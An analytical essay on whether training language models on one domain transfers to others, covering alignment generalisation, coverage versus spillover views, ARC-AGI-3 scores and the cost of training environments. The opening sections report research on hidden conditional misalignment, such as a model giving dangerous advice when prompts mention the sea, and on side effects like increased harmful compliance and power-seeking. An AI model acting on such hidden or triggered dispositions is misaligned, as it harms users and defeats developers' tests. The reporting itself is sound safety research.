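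Anthropic also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution (a statement of its values and character) and on stories about AIs that behave well. It reports in the same passage that this training reduced misbehaviour in the tests by more than a factor of three, although neither the documents nor the stories resembled the tests. Anthropic's impression is that teaching principles can work better than giving only examples of good behaviour. But the advice conversations are also examples, with reasons attached, so a fairer test of the principles would compare the same conversations with and without the reasons.

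In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training methods and data to reduce ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not optimised for, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is better than shallow generalisation, but it isn't evidence that reducing one failure, such as deception, also reduces another, such as sycophancy.

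Training for good traits can also have bad side effects. In Hunter and colleagues' experiments, making models more cooperative made them more willing to comply with harmful requests. Training them towards virtue ethics made them more spiteful, and training them to claim sentience often made them seek more power. A developer who writes synthetic data about one virtue therefore has to test whether the training changes other traits.

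A model can also pass the usual tests without having improved in general. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied three methods for reducing emergent misalignment. All three worked on the standard questions, but misalignment could return when the prompts resembled the training data. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* uses a similar setup, with a model trained on recipes in which about 30% of the fish dishes contained a toxic ingredient and all the other dishes were safe. The model then gave dangerous advice on other matters when the prompt mentioned the sea. The safe recipes had made the bad disposition conditional without removing it, and the condition had generalised from fish to the sea.

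### Dispositions and skills

Conduct spreads more easily than most skills partly because the model doesn't have to learn to do anything new. GPT-4o could already describe a Ponzi scheme before it was trained on bad car advice. In Li and colleagues' comparison, a prompt alone was enough to bring out harmful behaviour. Four models averaged 50 out of 100 for harmfulness when prompted to be evil, and 28 after fine-tuning on insecure code.

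Scores on tests of conduct are also easier to change than scores on tests of knowledge. Many different answers to "I'm bored" would count as harmful, while a question about contract law may have only one right answer. A change in attitude can therefore show up in answers on almost any subject, but it can't supply legal knowledge that the model lacks.

Still, both kinds of generalisation weaken with distance from the training data and depend on format. Much of the gain from reinforcement learning in mathematics also comes from drawing out abilities the model already has, which is closer to selecting a disposition than to learning a new skill. It is therefore more useful to distinguish selecting an existing ability from acquiring a new one.

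A developer can partly test whether training drew on existing behaviour by trying to get the same improvement with a prompt. If a prompt works, training may only have made that behaviour more likely. If no prompt works, the model may have learned something new, or the developer may have missed the right prompt. Success with a small amount of data does not reliably show that the model already had the behaviour, since about 30 example sentences taught GPT-2 Small a grammatical pattern it had been getting wrong.

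*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) uses deliberately artificial models to show that training may change which of several policies a model expresses without changing the policies themselves. A model might then behave well wherever the training data selects the good policy, but return to a bad one elsewhere.

For the developer with a million accounting exercises, this means habits could spread further than knowledge. Exercises that show careful checking might also make the model more careful with contracts, as puzzle solutions did with mathematics. But they won't teach it contract law. Exercises full of confident errors could make it less trustworthy on both accounting and contracts.

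## What the progress of leading models shows, and the dispute over it

Leading models improve every few months at a wide range of tasks, but this is indirect evidence of transfer because the companies that build them don't publish their training data. If a new model scores 20 points higher on an accounting test, its developer may have bought a million accounting exercises, or may have trained the model on something else that also improved its accounting. Outsiders can't tell which happened, and they can't calculate a transfer ratio without knowing what the developer targeted.

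People therefore explain the progress of leading models in two ways. The coverage view is that models improve mainly because developers keep adding tasks to the training data. The spillover view is that training on many tasks also makes models better at tasks nobody targeted. Most people in the dispute accept some of both, but disagree about how much each contributes and what follows from that.

### The case for coverage

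Forecasters usually divide AI progress into more computation and better algorithms. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that much of the progress they credit to algorithms comes from better data. The main example is Qwen3, which performs far better than the older Llama 2 even though their designs are practically identical. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Millidge suspects that Llama 2 would still outperform Qwen3 on material that nobody tests, such as obscure forum posts from 2008.

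Millidge compares this to the era of expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists. Developers now pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and worked answers for models to imitate. Millidge estimates that Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply such data, each had revenue of around $1 billion. Millidge takes the need for so much effort as a sign that models still lack the core of learning that a general intelligence must have.

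The comparison with expert systems goes too far in one respect. A rule in an expert system was useless for a case its author had not foreseen, whereas models trained on some murder mysteries improved just as much on others. Covering a type of task takes much less work than covering every task of that type.

*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from what the companies buy. They pay for environments that teach a model to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. Patel argues that this would be pointless if models were about to learn on the job as people do. Many jobs also consist largely of small skills specific to one workplace. One biologist Patel met has to judge whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looks like one. A developer could easily train a model to do this, but training separately for every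 such task in every laboratory would cost more than it saved.

The purchases suggest that the transfer ratio is below 1, but not that it is close to 0. Even if half of every gain carried over to other domains (a ratio of 0.5), training on Excel would improve a model's Excel skills twice as much as training on something else, and a company with millions of users would gladly pay for that. Patel accepts that training models to use common tools makes sense, but thinks people underrate how much work depends on local knowledge.

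In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, Andrew Ng describes the same piecemeal work, in which researchers gather and clean data for one niche at a time or build simulated environments for one narrow set of tasks. He still expects rapid progress, because these improvements add up and models generalise to a limited degree.

### How much of the progress comes from data

As a test, Millidge also proposed training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same amount of computation. The experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on Patel's site, did roughly this with seven model recipes and seven public collections of text from 2019 to 2025. The researchers measured the computation needed to reach a given average score on ten fairly easy tests. Newer data reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12.0, and newer model designs reduced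 it by a factor of 3.7.

The split between the data and design gains is rough. If the two gains multiplied, replacing both the data and the design would reduce computation by a factor of 44, but the combined gain was a factor of 1.57 per year, or about 15 over six years. The models were also tiny by current standards, and the researchers suspect that large models benefit less from careful filtering because they can store more.

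A bigger problem for the coverage view is that better data need not be narrower. Most of the newer collections were better-filtered web pages, not exercises aimed at particular skills, and the study left out synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A clearly reasoned web page might help with many tasks. However, one result hints at limited transfer. Models trained on The Pile, a varied collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and patents, did worse on tests in everyday English than models trained on ordinary web pages. The researchers suggest that The Pile's specialised text may have transferred little, although they expect its greater size to help larger models.

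Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, makes the same argument about recent models. Patel writes that it's not clear models have become much better at learning from a given amount of data, and that most of the improvement seems to come from more and better data. That would explain the source of the gains, but not how much each new batch of data helped on tasks it didn't cover.

### Replies to the coverage view

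A commenter under Patel's 2025 essay accepts the coverage view but denies that it implies slow progress. The commenter suggests considering the whole company rather than a single model. Tens of thousands of copies of a model could find out which skills customers need, build environments to teach them and train the next version. The company might need 1,000 times as much data as a person to learn a job, but could still learn it faster. The commenter admits that this wouldn't work for some skills, such as winning a war, because nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars to learn.

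The same commenter suggests that models trained in enough varied environments might acquire a general ability to cope with new situations, much as pretraining gave them general knowledge. This is closer to the spillover view, and it implies that transfer would grow with the variety of environments. The tool-use scaling law offers some support, since training on more apps helped with unfamiliar ones, but that study tested only tool use.

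Supporters of the spillover view often mention games. Successive Claude models got better at playing Pokémon on a public stream, which carried a notice that Claude had never trained on any Pokémon game. This suggests spillover, but the notice doesn't rule out training on other video games. The web is also full of Pokémon guides, so pretraining probably covered most of the facts a player needs. But if earlier models had read the guides too, the guides can't explain why later models play better. A plausible explanation is that training on code and tools taught the later models to keep useful notes and recover from mistakes, skills that also help in a long game.

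### Better environments and automated research

In September 2025, Ryan Greenblatt argued in Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* against the view that progress will suddenly speed up once companies replace their crude RL environments with good ones. Companies had probably been improving their environments throughout the previous year, so the existing trend already includes the effect of better environments. Steady trends are the sum of many advances that each look dramatic to the people working on them.

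If Greenblatt is right, a forecaster can extrapolate the trend in software engineering without knowing how much of it comes from targeting, as long as the targeting keeps growing. The trend is much less informative about a domain that nobody has targeted.

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, uses the coverage view to criticise a popular forecast that AI will first automate AI research and then quickly become superhuman at everything else. Reed thinks models get good at what they practise, so a company that concentrates on code and AI research will mostly get better code and AI research. Models have little to practise on for most other work. Text about raising money for a company or negotiating with a militia mostly describes the task without recording each step, whereas programmers leave behind the code itself. Reed doubts that simulations can supply the missing practice, because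 real customers' preferences emerge only when they choose in a real market.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) accepts that trained networks generalise badly, but distinguishes the networks from the methods used to train them. A network trained on chess is bad at Go, yet the same learning method, AlphaZero, can master either game. Automated researchers might therefore invent a method that learns a job from no more experience than a person needs. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and surroundings for four months, the method would have more than 300 years of experience per job.

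Reed anticipates this reply and objects that researchers can't judge a learning method without a varied set of real problems to test it on. Forethought answers that researchers could develop the method on some digital tasks and then test it on very different ones, such as specialised accounting software or an online game. This plan seems reasonable for work done on computers, but less so for tasks where success takes years to measure or depends on people who won't share their data.

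The transfer ratios from controlled experiments support Reed's view of the direct effects of training a model on AI research. We can't tell from them whether a new learning method would work in other domains, but the history of such methods is more encouraging. The transformer, for example, was designed for text but also works for images and sound.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation introduced in March 2026, is the best-known public test of how models handle unfamiliar tasks. It consists of small puzzle games that come without instructions, so players have to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan their moves. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that people can solve all the games, which need no language or outside knowledge.

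A model's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends heavily on the harness. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. An adapted version also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long sessions. OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that these two changes tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. The model had scored 7.8% with the standard harness, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) describe far better results from its successors.

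| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Leading models at launch | under 1% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | roughly tripled |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The rise from under 1% to 100% reflects both better models and a better harness. Comparing scores within the standard column is fairer, and the rise there, to 70.3%, is still very large for eight months.

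With the adapted harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", compared with at most 62.7% at any setting with the standard harness. So much of its apparent inability to handle new games came from losing track of earlier work.

Memorised solutions can't easily explain these results, because the games in the main test are not public. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful human on 96% of levels. The model wrote compact notes about each game's objects and rules in its own notation, and used them to plan. A model that does this has learned how to work out the rules of a new game, which is a fairly general skill.

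It's less clear where the skill came from, because the scores fit two explanations. ARC Prize publishes some of its games, so a developer could generate thousands of similar ones and train on them. The result would then show broad coverage of one type of game, with shallow generalisation to new examples. If OpenAI didn't do this, the skill must have come from training on other things, such as code and mathematics, and the result would be striking evidence of spillover.

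*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an open entry built around an open Qwen model. The system scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard, using one graphics card for nine hours. Its agents test guesses about the rules a few moves at a time, and record confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files. Frieder did not train the model on the test games, though one submission used weights from additional reinforcement learning. The result suggests that a model with a suitable routine for testing guesses can do well without special training on each game, but it doesn't show what Qwen's developers had trained the model on earlier.

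ARC Prize itself notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model impressive but says the key question is how robustly it can model new situations. Success on more games of this type wouldn't answer that. A better test would be a new task with vague goals and rules that can change halfway through.

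### Uneven abilities and scores that rise together

The coverage view predicts uneven abilities, because developers target some domains more than others. Leading models have shown this unevenness. OpenAI's post says that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding mathematical problem, when it was scoring very badly on puzzle games. The harness accounted for part of that contrast. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that in September GPT-6 Astra led on mathematics tests but not on software engineering. In November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that users were finding faults in GPT-6.2 Astra, which had just achieved a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3.

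But uneven abilities are also consistent with the spillover view. If other domains improve by half as much as the targeted one, a gap still opens between them. A large gap between two domains is evidence against complete transfer, but almost nobody claims that transfer is complete.

Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. Supporters of the spillover view can cite this as evidence that a shared ability is improving, but the same pattern can appear without any transfer. Suppose a developer trains three successive models on 10, 20 and 30 million exercises in each of law, coding and accounting. Even if each domain improves only through its own exercises, all three scores will rise together because the developer added exercises in every domain. Larger models and more computation would strengthen the correlation further.

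Comparing models of the same age would be more informative. If skills transfer between subjects, a model that is unusually good at mathematics for its date should usually be better than its rivals at law too. If skills don't transfer and each developer has a limited budget, that model should be no better at law, and perhaps slightly worse. Epoch AI's finding about GPT-6 Astra fits the second pattern, but it covers only one model and two neighbouring subjects, which is far too little to settle the matter. A proper comparison would need many models and some tests that no developer had a reason to target.

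Rising scores, uneven abilities and heavy spending on environments are therefore compatible with both views. The solutions to open mathematical problems and unseen puzzle games rule out the extreme coverage view that a model can handle only close copies of its training examples, but not a moderate view in which mathematics and puzzle games are among the domains that developers have covered best.

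### What it would cost to cover everything

If transfer is weak, a developer has to target each domain separately, and whether that is practical depends on the price of training environments. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science*, a copy of a website for training agents often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. Greenblatt estimated that a company could reasonably spend $1 billion on environments, enough for 10 million at $100 each or 100,000 at $10,000 each.

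A simple model shows how much the transfer ratio matters. Suppose useful work consists of 1,000 domains, close to the number of occupations in the US government's classification. Suppose also that covering one domain directly takes 1,000 environments at $10,000 each, or $10 million. The $10,000 might pay for about a week of a skilled engineer's time, which is what the supplier Mechanize spends on each environment, according to Reed. A domain counts as covered once it has received at least 90% of the gain that direct training would give.

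Let r be the transfer ratio, and suppose each targeted domain closes a share r of the remaining gap in every other domain. After the developer has targeted k domains, an untargeted one has received

1 − (1 − r)^k

of the full gain. If r is 0.5, this comes to 50%, 75%, 87.5% and then 93.8%, so four targeted domains are enough to cover all the others. If r is 0.1, it takes 22. If r is 0, the developer has to target all 1,000.

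This is probably too optimistic, because spillover may reach only related domains. Spillover from different domains may also overlap. If every domain teaches the same habit of checking one's work, targeting a second domain adds no further spillover. The table shows how many domains the developer must target under each assumption, and the cost.

| Transfer ratio | Adds up across all domains | Adds up within groups of 20 | Doesn't add up |
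|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 ($10 billion) | 1,000 ($10 billion) | 1,000 ($10 billion) |
| 0.1 | 22 ($220 million) | 1,000 ($10 billion) | 1,000 ($10 billion) |
| 0.5 | 4 ($40 million) | 200 ($2 billion) | 1,000 ($10 billion) |

How spillover accumulates matters more than its size. A ratio of 0.1 that adds up across all domains saves more money than a ratio of 0.5 that stays within groups. In the last column, the other domains start with part of the gain and might need less data, so at a ratio of 0.5 the cost could fall to about $5 billion.

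The middle column seems closest to the experiments. Practice in rebuilding programs also helped with other work on code, and the gains from training on one image test spread mostly to tests from the same domain. The group size is a guess, though, and it makes a big difference. With ten groups of 100 domains, a ratio of 0.1 would require 220 targeted domains instead of 1,000.

A company of OpenAI's size could afford even $10 billion, since Greenblatt estimated OpenAI's total spending in 2025 at about $30 billion. Other assumptions could raise the cost far more than a low transfer ratio does. If Patel is right about local skills, each occupation might have 100 versions that need separate training. There would then be 100,000 domains, and training for all of them would cost $1 trillion with no transfer.

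Computation may also cost more than the environments. Greenblatt guessed that training on one hard software task costs $10 to $1,000, but a commenter on Redwood Research's blog thinks this is 10 to 100 times too low. At the commenter's highest figure of $100,000 per environment, training on a million environments would cost $100 billion. Building a million environments at one per week would take people about 20,000 working years, so language models would probably have to build most of them, as they already do for tool-using agents.

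### What each ratio implies for forecasts

At a ratio of 0, progress in one domain doesn't help predict progress in another. If models proved famous conjectures, that would be no reason to expect them to run a business sooner. A forecast should depend on which domains developers are paying for, how well people have recorded the work and whether a program can check the results. Models could still learn common office tasks quickly, because a rich company can afford to cover them one by one. They would learn work with few records and slow feedback last, and automating AI research would speed this up only by producing a better learning method or cheaper data.

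At 0.1, the forecast is much the same unless small gains from very different domains add up. Sampling error could easily hide the gain in a law score from training on coding at first, but similar gains from 20 other domains could eventually raise the score a lot. To detect this, forecasters would need to test successive models on large sets of problems from neglected domains.

At 0.5, neglected domains would improve soon after the targeted ones, provided that the spillover reaches them. A broad index of capabilities would be a good guide to performance on work that no benchmark covers. A lack of environments for an obscure occupation would do little to protect it. Reed's argument would also be much weaker, because practice at AI research would directly improve many other skills.

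These forecasts differ most for work that nobody has targeted, which also has the fewest public tests. Developers could help without releasing their training data by listing the domains they targeted for each new model and publishing its scores on a few they deliberately left out.
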